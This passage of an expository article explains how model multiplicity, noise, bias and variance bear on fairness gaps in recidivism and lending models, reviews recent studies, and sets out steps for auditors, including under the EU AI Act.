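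1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

The models from the first stage were wrong about 35% of the test releases. If the 78 models have a similar error rate, μ is about 27 and the bound is about 54%, little better than coin tosses. The measured figure was 91%, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people. The models' weights differed considerably, but their errors largely overlapped, and they disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that the restrictions on the models may have increased agreement, which fits the earlier point that a restricted class leaves fewer people with a model that would reverse their decision. They also warn that the unanimity on the 70% applies only to this pool of models.

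For the inmates in dispute, one proposal is to use the lowest risk that any model in the pool assigns, so that one favourable model is enough to classify someone as unlikely to reoffend. The comparison is with CatBoost, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended.

| Results for 2019 releases | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged, among those who did not reoffend | Missed, among those who did |
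| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RisCanvi as used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Scoring systems from the first stage | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk in the pool | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Given that 29% of the people released in 2019 reoffended, the lowest-risk policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people than the scoring systems from the first stage, but misses about 77 more who reoffend. RisCanvi as used misses far more people who reoffend than either, because it predicts that almost nobody will.

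Singh and Castillo defend the trade-off on the grounds that a wrong high score harms the prisoner, who can't see the models and so can't easily contest it. The policy works like an automatic successful appeal. Unlike a majority vote, it also lets staff trace each score to one readable model. Its drawbacks are the risk to public safety and the loss of consistency, since different models assess different people. If the pool of models changes between assessments, a prisoner's progress may not show in the score.

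The policy also beat a majority vote, a random choice of model and a highest-risk policy on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy among those who reoffend and among those who don't. But much of its advantage may have little to do with multiplicity. Singh and Castillo say it succeeded because most people don't reoffend and because the training data lacked recently released people who stayed out of prison. Both conditions would favour any method that lowers scores. The policy's balanced accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 70.0% for the scoring systems from the first stage, so it mostly reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. One model with a higher threshold would do the same, and testing it would show how much the other 77 models add.

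## What causes an error gap between groups

To find scoring systems for assessing Catalan prisoners, Singh and Castillo searched nearly equally good models for the ones with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups. Such a search helps only if equally good models have different gaps. A *group gap*, the difference between two groups in an error rate or in the rate of favourable decisions, can also come from noise, statistical bias or variance.

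### One gap, four causes

Suppose a lender's risk scores have an average squared error of 0.22 for applicants in group A and 0.18 for those in group B. Each error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance, so a difference in any one of them can produce the 0.04 gap.

| Where the groups differ | A: noise + squared bias + variance | B: noise + squared bias + variance | What narrows the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
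| Variance | 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.05 | 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 | more records of A, or averaging |
| Noise | 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 | better features for A |
| Bias | 0.16 + 0.05 + 0.01 | 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 | a different class of models |

A gap in variance means that scores for people in group A change more from one training run to the next. This could happen if the lender has a fifth as many past borrowers from A as from B, since variance is often inversely proportional to the number of records. Collecting more records from A could bring its variance down to 0.01 and close the gap. Averaging five models trained on separate samples also helps, because it cuts the variance to a fifth. The errors then fall to 0.18 for A and 0.172 for B, and the gap to 0.008.

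If the groups differ in noise, collecting more loans with the same features does not reduce that difference, but adding a feature can. Suppose group B has a noise of 0.16. Half of group A have ordinary credit files and a default risk of 20%, so their noise is also 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The other half have almost empty files, and the lender knows only that 40% of them default. Their noise is 0.24, which brings the average for group A to 0.20. From rent records, the lender might learn that a third of the people with empty files have a risk of 80% and the rest a risk of 20%. With that feature, the noise is 0.16 for everybody in A and the gap disappears.

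A gap in bias means that the hypothesis class suits one group better than the other. For example, default risk in group B might rise steadily with debt, while in group A people with no debt are also risky because many of them have never managed a loan. A linear model trained mostly on B will underestimate the risk of A's debt-free applicants, however many records it has. The lender needs a hypothesis class that includes curves.

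The remaining cause is the choice of model. Suppose the noise is 0.16 in both groups and the lender has found two models. Model 1 has errors of 0.22 for A and 0.18 for B, while model 2 has an error of 0.20 for each. Both have an overall error of 0.20, so the lender can't choose between them on accuracy. Switching from model 1 to model 2 would remove the gap immediately, but it would raise the error for B from 0.18 to 0.20. If the lender's procedure produces each model half the time, its average gap is 0.02. Noise, bias and variance describe that average, so they can't explain why the model in use has a gap of 0.04 or none.

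Causes can also cancel out. If A has 0.04 more noise than B, 0.04 less squared bias and the same variance, the gap is zero, even though the lender has worse information about A and a worse model for B.

### Splitting a measured gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proved that the expected gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. For squared error, this follows directly from the bias-variance decomposition. For false positive and false negative rates, they used Domingos's definitions. With those definitions, making a procedure more stable can raise a group's error rate.

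"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) tests whether more training data would close the error gap between men and women in a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Using census records of 32,561 people, a random forest missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut this gap by 40%. The paper estimates the gap that would remain with unlimited data by fitting a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error, where n is the number of training records and δ is the error that more records can't remove. It estimates that the gap in missed cases would level off at about four percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates, which were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, would stay at about eight.

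Some of the remaining gap is probably noise. One method estimated the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The model also missed high earners more often among female managers and executives (41.2%) than among male ones (15.7%), and Chen and colleagues suggest that finer job categories might help. In another task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. They estimate that collecting more reviews of books by women could eliminate this gap.

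In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group to reduce bias raised the error of both groups, because each model had fewer records to learn from. Noise and bias are hard to tell apart, but a developer can estimate how two models differ in bias on the same groups, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) borrows terms from predictive uncertainty to divide discrimination into two parts. *Aleatoric discrimination* is measured by the highest accuracy any model could reach, given perfect knowledge of the population, while keeping the group gap below a chosen size. *Epistemic discrimination* is how far a developer's model falls short of that limit.

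The two splits can give different answers about the same model, because Chen and colleagues divide up the gap between groups, while Wang and colleagues divide up the accuracy that a developer loses while keeping the gap small. Suppose the best possible predictor is wrong about 30% of A and 20% of B, and the features show which group a person belongs to. If the developer must make the error rates equal, no model can be right more than 70% of the time, because A's error can't go below 30%. Now suppose the developer's model is wrong about 34% of each group. In Chen and colleagues' terms, there is no gap, only differences that cancel. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the model has four percentage points of epistemic discrimination, since it is right 66% of the time and could be right 70% of the time with equal error rates.

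Wang and colleagues compared five methods for reducing gaps against an estimate of the limit, using census, COMPAS, credit and school data. The best methods came close to the limit, so the researchers expect little benefit from new methods of this kind on these datasets. They trained and tested on the same full dataset to remove sampling error, so the results don't show how the methods perform with few records. In another test, they erased up to 70% of the entries for one group and 10% for the other, then filled the blanks with the most common value, which lowered the limit. By their definition, this drop is aleatoric discrimination, although anyone with the original file could undo it.

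### Should fairness ignore errors that come from noise?

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, argue that developers should equalise only the errors that come from epistemic uncertainty. A developer who equalises total error rates may have to reverse predictions for people whose outcomes are clear, to offset unpredictable errors elsewhere. In their illustration, two models each classify 80% of cases correctly. A model with equal false positive rates classifies only 68% correctly, and it rejects several people who clearly belong with those the other models accept.

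They use multiplicity to find the errors that matter:

1. They train many models and keep those whose accuracy is close to the best, within one percentage point on the real data.
2. They mark everybody about whom two of these models conflict.
3. Where all the models agree, they attribute any mistakes to noise and leave them alone.
4. For the disputed people, they draw a model at random for each decision, with probabilities that bring the two groups' expected error rates as close together as possible.

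On COMPAS, the most accurate linear model wrongly flagged African-American defendants 19 percentage points more often than white defendants. A thorough search identified half of the defendants as disputed, and the method cut the gap among them from 11 points to 1. Across all defendants, the gap was still 14 points.

Ali and colleagues propose attributing much of that remaining gap to noise, which is justified only if the hypothesis class is rich enough. If it isn't, all the models can agree because they share a bias, as they would about the debt-free applicants in group A. Ali and colleagues state this assumption, but they used linear models in their main tests.

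The result also depends on how thoroughly one searches for conflicting models. With a quicker search, only 12% of people counted as disputed. Ali and colleagues compared their method with a conventional one that equalises total error rates. The conventional method's model was right 66% of the time, the same as the most accurate model. It cut the gap among the supposedly undisputed people from 23 points to 9, so its predictions for some of them must have differed from those of the other models.

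A more basic objection is that noise depends on which features are collected. If a lender doesn't collect rent records, the extra error for people with empty files is noise, and a rule that ignores noise would leave that error in place. The lender could even make a gap acceptable under the rule by declining to collect the features that predict A's outcomes. Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, and conclude instead that developers should measure them.

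The recorded outcomes may be discriminatory. Suppose 30% of each group reoffend, but the police detect 90% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B. The records then show reoffending rates of 27% and 18%, and noise of 0.197 and 0.148, although the true rates are equal. Someone who trusts the records would attribute the gap in noise to chance, but it comes entirely from the difference in detection. Neither more records of the same kind nor a richer class of models would reveal this. Chen and colleagues treat such bias in the recorded outcomes as outside the scope of their work.

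### Do gaps disappear when many models vote?

Cooper and colleagues suspected that many error gaps reported in the research literature come from studying too few models. To estimate how much models vary, they split each dataset into training and test data in ten ways and trained 101 models on bootstrap samples for each split. With random forests on COMPAS, the models' predictions were almost evenly divided for nearly a quarter of the people in the test data. This instability affected the racial groups about equally. On the census data, predictions were less stable for men than for women.

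The models then voted, and the ensemble abstained if self-consistency was below 0.75, meaning the vote was closer than about 85 to 15. In a second version, each of the 101 voters was itself an ensemble, which makes the votes more stable and abstentions rarer. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points. The gaps after voting exclude people for whom the ensemble abstained.

| Data and type of error | Average gap of single models | Vote with abstention | Vote among ensembles, with abstention |
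| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, false positives, logistic regression | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Census income, false negatives, random forests | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages 2017, false negatives, random forests | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmark datasets, with the census data as one of two exceptions, are close to fair before anybody applies a method for reducing gaps. The COMPAS gap was already 2.1 points before ensemble voting, and the mortgage gap grew with voting, so voting did not make the gaps small. Voting reduced errors for both groups of mortgage applicants, but more for non-Hispanic applicants than for Hispanic ones.

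Single models differed widely in their group error rates. Suppose half of the models have a gap of eight points against group A and half have a gap of four points against group B. The average gap is two points against A, but a researcher who trains one model will report either eight points against A or four against B. The variance row in the table of causes describes a different case, where predictions for A are less stable than predictions for B. There, the average gap is 0.04 even over a million models, and a developer can shrink it only by making the predictions for A more stable.

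Cooper and colleagues report that Ko and colleagues later saw fairness emerge from combining neural networks into ensembles too. Ali and colleagues' results on COMPAS look very different. Their gap of 19 points in false positives is an average over five runs with different splits of the data, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single model. Cooper and colleagues also prepared the data differently and compared different groups, white and non-white defendants.

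The error rates may also differ in what they measure. On the census data, Chen and colleagues' random forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Cooper and colleagues report 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, with the higher rate for men. The figures would agree if Cooper and colleagues divided the number of missed high earners by everyone in the group. About 11% of the women and 31% of the men in these data earn more than $50,000, and 0.448 × 0.11 is about 5%, while 0.388 × 0.31 is about 12%. This is an inference from the numbers, since the formula Cooper and colleagues give divides by high earners only.

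Cooper and colleagues report false positive rates on COMPAS of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of about two percentage points. If these rates are shares of all defendants, not just those who did not reoffend, the gap is larger than it looks. For example, if half of the non-white defendants and 60% of the white defendants did not reoffend, the models wrongly flagged 29% and 21% of those who did not reoffend, a gap of about eight points.

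Abstention can also hide a gap. Suppose an ensemble abstains on 40% of the good borrowers in group A and 10% of those in group B, and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest in each group. Its error rates are equal for the borrowers it classifies, but if the lender rejects everybody on whom the ensemble abstains, it rejects 46% of A's good borrowers and 19% of B's. On the census data, the ensembles abstained more often for men. Cooper and colleagues think that uneven abstention may still be better than uneven errors, because another process can then decide those cases. They found that the predictions they withheld on the census data would have been wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 17% for single models on everybody.

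"Close to fair" therefore means that two groups have similar error rates, measured against the recorded outcomes, among the people who receive a prediction. Their approval rates can still differ, and equal error rates can still be unjust if they are measured against biased arrest records.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

US law on *disparate impact* concerns gaps in approval rates for credit, housing and employment. In a lending case, a rejected applicant first shows that the lender approves one protected group less often than another. The lender then responds that its method serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default accurately. The applicant can still win by producing a *less discriminatory alternative*, a method that serves the need equally well with a smaller gap. In 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement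 low priority. Dai and colleagues argued that November that the written law had not changed and that the threat of liability remained.

Multiplicity makes the last step of a claim easier, because a lender that could have used many equally accurate models can't easily argue that accuracy required its gap. Dai and colleagues calculated how much a lender could narrow the gap by searching for other models. They start from an estimate of the Bayes-optimal predictor and reverse predictions one at a time, beginning with the people nearest the threshold. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group B and 50 of 100 from group A. Approving ten more from A closes the gap. If each of the ten has a 52% chance of default, each reversal adds 0.04 expected errors. The ten together add 0.4 errors among 200 applicants, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If each has a 70% chance of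 default, accuracy drops by two percentage points.

Removing the gap in approval rates, or in favourable predictions, reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German credit records and US health records, and by slightly more than two points on the census data. Models drawn at random from the Rashomon set had much larger gaps than the model with the smallest gap, so the study recommends that companies search deliberately for models with small gaps.

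These figures show what is possible when the hypothesis class contains every way of assigning predictions to the people in the data. Dai and colleagues' search also uses group membership directly, and legal scholars disagree about whether that is lawful. A lender can instead train models without using group membership and compare their gaps afterwards. On the German data, with a tolerance of two points, the best of 40 randomly drawn models would have a gap about 46% smaller than the starting model's.

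Reducing the gap in approvals between two groups can increase the gap in errors. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants in group B would repay, and 70 of 100 in group A. A perfect model approves exactly these people, so it has no gap in errors and a ten-point gap in approvals. Approving ten more people from A equalises approvals but makes the model wrong about 10% of A and nobody in B.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, use the same kind of reasoning to test the defence that a gap is unavoidable. In the example, the rule with equal approvals is correct for 190 of 200 people, so for any model that is right at most 95% of the time, some rule does at least as well with no gap in approvals. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the defence rarely works, because real models are seldom accurate enough. But the rule uses the outcomes, which the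 lender doesn't know when it decides, so its existence doesn't mean anyone could have found it.

Laufer and colleagues also show that an applicant can almost always construct an alternative that looks better on existing data. For example, a rule could approve only the people who repaid in the lender's original records and everybody who has applied since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new, but no lender could use it. They therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants. A court can't simply check this on recent applicants, because the lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

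A lender that searches for the model with the smallest gap faces a related problem. Suppose it has 100 models, all with a true gap of four points, and measures each gap with a standard error of two points. The smallest measured gap will be near or below zero, because the lowest of 100 measurements is typically about 2.5 standard errors below the average. The lender would believe it had removed the gap, but the gap among new applicants would still be four points.

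To test how much of a reduction in the gap holds on new data, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 variants of several kinds of model, changing only the training sample or the seed. They drew up to 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates on one part of the data, and measured its gap on another part. They repeated this 2,000 times. On the census data, the chosen model still had a smaller gap for every kind of model, with reductions from 0.6 points for random forests with different seeds to 4.5 points for decision trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful to the decision-maker, by a measure that rewards true positives and penalises false ones. On the German credit data, which contain only 1,000 records and started with a small gap, they found no statistically significant reduction.

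The search often failed to pick the model with the smallest gap on new data. When the researchers resampled the training data for random forests, it picked that model in 37% of repetitions on the census data and in about 1% on the German data, which is no better than choosing one of 100 models at random. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against penalising companies for rejecting a model that later turns out to be fairer.

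Papers also define an alternative differently. Laufer and colleagues compare overall accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which develops a statistical test of whether an alternative exists, requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. Under that definition, model 2 in the lender's example would not qualify as an alternative to model 1, because its error is higher for group B.

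Searching among good models can't help people whom all of them misjudge. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) study decisions about scarce places, such as ten jobs for hundreds of applicants. In a small example, ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to select four qualified people and one unqualified person, but two good models produce only two of them. In a health care case study, they compared the selections made by a sample of good models with all equally useful selections. The models never produced many of the less discriminatory selections, and an ensemble's selection wasn't representative of the equally useful ones either.

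They give several reasons besides the difficulty of listing every good model. Decision-makers usually pick the people with the best scores, without any randomness. The features and training data may also lead every good model to rate some qualified people as risky. Those errors come from shared bias or noise, so correcting them requires better features or a richer class of models. Many of the 60 selections can also be identified only in hindsight, because an employer doesn't know in advance who is qualified. In the meantime, a lottery weighted by score, which Jain and colleagues mention as an alternative to strict ranking, would give people with poor scores a chance.

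## How to audit without mixing the three up

An auditor of a lender's model usually works with predictions from several models and a file of known outcomes. She can use these to study multiplicity, uncertainty or variance, depending on which models she keeps and what she compares them with. Four mistakes are especially easy to make.

### Treating seeds as if they covered every good model

A lender trains 100 networks on the same loan data, changing only the random seed. All 100 give the same prediction for 97% of applicants, and the lender reports that the choice of model doesn't matter for those people.

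If none of the 100 networks reverses an applicant's rejection, the auditor can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of further runs would, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%. This bound covers one training recipe and one file of loans, not models that use other features or another hypothesis class. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* points out that N records allow 2ᴺ sets of yes-or-no predictions, and that ordinary training may never reach some of the accurate ones. Most of those are of no practical interest, but a sensible rival, such as the earlier model that uses feature B, can be just as hard to reach by changing seeds.

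The medical image study *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* trained 50 networks for each combination of image collection and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. The 50 networks disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images with one design and about 50% of breast ultrasounds with another. Both figures are minimum estimates of ambiguity, because a sample of models can miss some disagreements. A careful auditor would report the conditions with each figure, such as "at least 1.2% over 50 sets of starting weights and one training file."

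### Treating a score near 0.5 as proof of arbitrariness

Suppose a lender rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 0.5, and an auditor calls the rejection of an applicant who scored 0.52 arbitrary. If 100 good models, trained in different ways, all score her between 0.51 and 0.53, her predicted chance of default is close to even, but the rejection doesn't depend on which of these models the lender uses. Conversely, a rejection based on a score of 0.9 can depend on the choice of model, because another good model may give the same person 0.3.

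Frohnapfel and colleagues make a version of this mistake in their test with artificial data, where a coin toss decided the outcome for half of the cases. They took the true conflict ratio of those cases to be 0.5 and judged each set of models by how close it came. But the coin toss determines p, and the conflict ratio depends on q. Models that all predict 1 for these cases are as accurate in the long run as any others, and their conflict ratio is 0. This objection doesn't affect the practical advice to vary the training data. In further tests that didn't assume a true value, using five types of model on a range of real datasets, bootstrap samples revealed more conflict in nearly every case.

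### Treating agreement as proof of accuracy

Suppose all 100 of a lender's models agree about 700 of 1,000 applicants, and an auditor approves those 700 decisions without further checks. If the models are wrong about 15% of them, she has approved 105 errors. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found images that all 50 networks misclassified, and comparing the networks can't reveal such errors. Switching to a larger network reduced the share of these images among abdominal CT scans and eye scans, partly because some of the shared errors became disagreements, which an auditor could notice.

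Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate give the same warning in the 2026 paper *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, and test how useful agreement is for choosing which cases an expert should review. Their consistency score is the distance of the models' average score from 0.5, minus the average amount by which the individual models' scores move when the input changes slightly. If the average score is 0.80 and the models' scores move by 0.05 on average, consistency is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Cases below a chosen cut-off go to an expert. A wrong prediction with a steady average score of 0.95 would get a high consistency score, such as 0.44, and would not be reviewed.

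One study adapted existing language models to two text tasks and two tables of personal data. For each combination of model and task, it changed only the random seed and kept 100 models whose error was within three percentage points of the best. On the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the average of all 100 was wrong about 17% of the time.

| Models averaged | Share of errors that no expert reviewed |
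| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 40% |
| 3 | about 25% |
| 100 | about 15% |

With one model, unreviewed errors made up about 7% of all cases. Banerjee and colleagues describe the share with all 100 models as close to zero, but 15% of a 17% error rate is still about 2.6%, and they report a figure near 5% across all their tasks. Averaging three models produced more than half of the improvement in the table, and the results changed little beyond ten.

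The gain requires experts to review up to a third of the cases here. The study set the cut-off so that this share would be at most the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points. It also assumes that experts are always right. Since only the seed varied, the study doesn't show how the method performs when the rival models come from other data.

### Treating one model's prediction set as a measure of multiplicity

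Conformal prediction gave the applicant with a score of 0.56 a set containing both default and repayment. Each such set comes from one model and its errors on held-out loans. Every other good model might give her the same score, and two models can also give a person single-outcome sets that contradict each other. An auditor who finds that 25% of applicants have a two-outcome set therefore can't conclude that 25% of decisions depend on the choice of model.

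Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, measured how much prediction sets depend on the developer's choices. They used German social security records, which cover about 1.8 million people, to predict at the start of a spell of unemployment whether it would last more than a year. They built 900 modelling pipelines, one for every combination of these options:

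- three training set sizes, from 1,000 to 25,000 cases;
- three time windows for the training data;
- five choices of which personal features to leave out, including none;
- keeping or dropping non-German job seekers in the training data;
- scaling the features or not;
- five types of model.

For each pipeline, they calibrated the sets on 86,692 cases from 2015, aiming to include the true outcome 90% of the time, and tested them on 89,710 cases from 2016. Each set held one or two outcomes, and the average ranged from 1.11 to 1.33 across pipelines, so between 11% and 33% of people had an undecided set, meaning one with two outcomes. The type of model explained about 31% of the variation between pipelines, scaling 19% and the size of the training set 18%.

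Across the 900 pipelines, median coverage (the share of people whose prediction set contained the true outcome) was 91.2% overall, 92.7% for non-German men and 88.6% for non-German women. Methods that combine many trees gave smaller sets on average but lower coverage for non-German women, so a developer who chose a pipeline only for its small sets would have reduced these women's coverage. Broden and colleagues recommend pipelines with similar set sizes across groups when caseworkers review many people, and pipelines with similar coverage across groups when the system is mostly automated.

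Broden and colleagues' results describe pipelines and groups, so they can't show how often two pipelines conflict about one job seeker. Two pipelines could each leave 20% of people undecided, with no one in both groups. The 900 pipelines are not a Rashomon set either, since the less accurate ones weren't discarded first. The study covered a single application, and the most influential choices may differ in others.

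### The auditor's own sampling error

Every figure in an audit also depends on which people are in the test data. With 200 people and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%.

This makes it hard to decide which models are equally good. Suppose two models disagree about 20 of the 200 people. Exactly one of them is right about each of the 20, so if they are equally good in the population, the difference between their measured error rates has a standard error of √20/200, or 2.2 percentage points. An auditor with a tolerance of one point would often exclude a good model or admit a worse one.

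*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* set the tolerance with a statistical test instead. Accuracy differed by up to 16% between networks that differed only in their starting weights, but the test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best one of the same kind. Performance on the validation images, which developers use to choose a model, was also a poor predictor of performance on the test images. However, a tolerance based on sampling error is wider with fewer test cases. A 95% interval around an error rate of 20% reaches about 26% with 200 people and 20.6% with 20,000. An auditor with 200 people would therefore admit more models and could report more multiplicity, although the models are the same.

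Measured error rates can also differ between groups by chance. If the 200 people form two groups of 100 with the same true error rate of 20%, the measured gap has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. If the true rates are instead 25% and 15%, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the gap only about four times in ten.

The problem grows with the number of groups. If the 200 people are divided into ten groups of 20, all with a true error rate of 20%, the measured error rates of the best and worst groups will typically differ by about 27 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) finds that six common ways of summarising such differences all overstate the true differences on average. For the variance across groups, the excess equals the average squared standard error of the groups' results, so an auditor can subtract it. If the measured variance is 0.012 and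 the average squared standard error is 0.008, the corrected variance is 0.004, and the typical difference from the average falls from 11 points to about 6.

Bootstrap intervals need a larger correction, because resampling the test data adds sampling error a second time. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 people in 100 equal-sized groups with no true differences between them. None of the 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero when the variance was uncorrected or corrected only once, but 99.7% did when it was corrected for both rounds of sampling. On census income data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal rates.

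More recent work deals with groups too small to test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest share of rejections that would count as evidence for a group of a given size. If a lender rejects half of all applicants and every member of a group of four, the result isn't significant at the 5% level, because it would happen by chance one time in 16. In tests for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the researchers planted a 15-point gap in artificial data, and their method confirmed it in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120.

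Audits often involve small groups. In the benchmark of clinical risk models in *KAISEN* (2026), the median of 78 patient subgroups had 308 members in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such groups unresolved and publishing the raw gap, its interval and the number of people. The auditor can then collect more data, merge groups, or look for other evidence of harm, for example by checking which features the model uses and how staff apply its predictions.

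### Which quantity answers which complaint

The table lists six complaints that an audit might have to address.

| Complaint | Quantity | What varies | What stays fixed | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Another good model would have accepted me" | multiplicity (ambiguity, conflict ratio) | the model, among all those within ε | ε and the data that decide which models qualify | search for a model that reverses the decision, or count votes in a varied set of good models | a narrower class or tolerance, if the lender can justify it |
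| "Nobody could have predicted my outcome" | noise, p(1 − p) | the outcome, among people with the same features | the features | outcomes of many similar past borrowers | better features |
| "You know too little about people like me" | epistemic uncertainty | the models that the data leave plausible | the training data | spread of the scores, as a lower bound | records of similar people |
| "Another sample would have changed my result" | variance (or self-consistency) | the training sample and the seed | the training procedure | retrain on bootstrap samples and keep every model | more records, averaging |
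| "All your models misjudge people like me" | statistical bias | the training sample and the seed, averaged out | the training procedure | compare the average score with outcomes in a group of similar people | a richer hypothesis class, less regularization |
| "Your model makes more mistakes about my group" | group gap | the people in the test data | the model in use | error rates by group, with intervals | depends on the cause |

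The variance and group-gap rows both involve resampling, but of different data. To estimate variance, the auditor resamples the training loans and trains new models. To put an interval around the gap of the model in use, she keeps that model and resamples the test loans. This interval does not measure how much the gap would change if the lender retrained.

### An order of steps

An auditor with access to the lender's data and training code could proceed as follows.

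1. Write down the threshold, the cost of each mistake, the tolerance ε and the types of model that count as sensible. Do this before comparing models, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can make multiplicity look as large or small as one likes.
2. Count the people in each group and calculate the smallest gap that the data could reveal.
3. Test the model in use on records that played no part in training or choosing it. Report its error rate, its calibration and the gaps between groups, all with intervals.
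4. Rerun the lender's own training procedure many times, say 200, with new seeds and bootstrap samples. Calculate self-consistency from all 200 models, including the poor ones, and compare their average score with the outcomes in each large group to look for bias.
5. Add models with other features, settings and types, then discard those outside the tolerance. Use one half of the test data to decide which models qualify and the other half to count conflicts. Report ambiguity and the conflict ratios, together with the number of models and what varied between them.
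6. Estimate how predictable the outcome is from the default rates of people with similar features. The models' votes can't replace this step, since they estimate q.
7. Calculate the error rate among the people about whom all the good models agree.

The models from step 4 can be used again in step 5, as long as the auditor calculates self-consistency before discarding any.

The auditor might report that the model in use is wrong on about 20% of 2,000 test loans, give or take 1.8 points. When the lender repeats its procedure 200 times, 70% of applicants get the same prediction every time. For 25% of applicants, the auditor found at least one model within one point of the best that reverses the decision. For the other 75%, the agreed prediction was wrong 14% of the time.

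### What an outsider can't estimate

A journalist or regulator may only be able to submit cases to the deployed model and read its scores. If she also knows the outcomes for those cases, she can measure the error rate, calibration and gaps between groups, and construct prediction sets. For loans, she will usually lack outcomes for rejected applicants.

She can't measure self-consistency, ambiguity or conflict ratios, because these require other models. She also can't split the error into noise, bias and variance, because an error rate of 20% could come from an excellent model of an unpredictable outcome or from a poor model of a predictable one.

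Some researchers try to predict instability from one model by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the score changes. Banerjee and colleagues found that, in classifying film reviews, one such measure tracked the actual disagreement among 100 models much less well than measures based on several models. Nearly all the measures they tested improved with five models instead of one, with smaller gains after that. The score's distance from 0.5, used alone, also did worse than their combined measure.

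An outsider who has records with the same features and outcomes can train her own models. If one of them is as accurate as the lender's and reverses a decision, she has shown that multiplicity exists, but not how much. If one of them is wrong only 15% of the time on a large test set, at least five points of the lender's 20% error rate can't be noise. She can't estimate the variance of the lender's training procedure without knowing the procedure.

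### Individual performance under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that companies keep several accurate alternative models and provide a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each person. Under the EU AI Act, the *provider* develops a system and the *deployer* uses it. The provider often can't know in advance whom the deployer will assess, so the tool has to work on new cases. If the models conflict strongly about someone, a human should be involved in the decision.

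They base the proposal on three parts of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services:

- Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Frohnapfel and colleagues interpret this broadly as how well the system serves its purpose, citing a European Commission document that distinguishes accuracy in this sense from the share of correct predictions.
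- Article 11, with Annex IV(3), requires technical documentation for the authorities that includes the degree of accuracy for "specific persons".
- Article 13(3)(b) requires instructions for deployers that describe, "when appropriate", the system's performance regarding "specific persons".

They conclude that providers must report performance for individuals, possibly using conflict ratios. They acknowledge that the Act doesn't currently require deployers to check every person.

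Frohnapfel and colleagues' legal argument is weaker than their quotations suggest, because they leave out the words "or groups of persons", which follow "specific persons" in both passages of the Act. A provider could therefore argue that error rates by age or sex are enough. They also expect technical standards, which European standards bodies were still writing, to determine how providers assess performance in practice.

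They prefer multiplicity to other measures of uncertainty because it requires only retraining, works with any type of model and is easy to explain. But the conflict ratio is 0 for someone whom every model misjudges, so it doesn't measure accuracy. To know how far to trust a prediction, a caseworker would also need the estimated risk and the error rate for similar people.

The paper gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for some systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).
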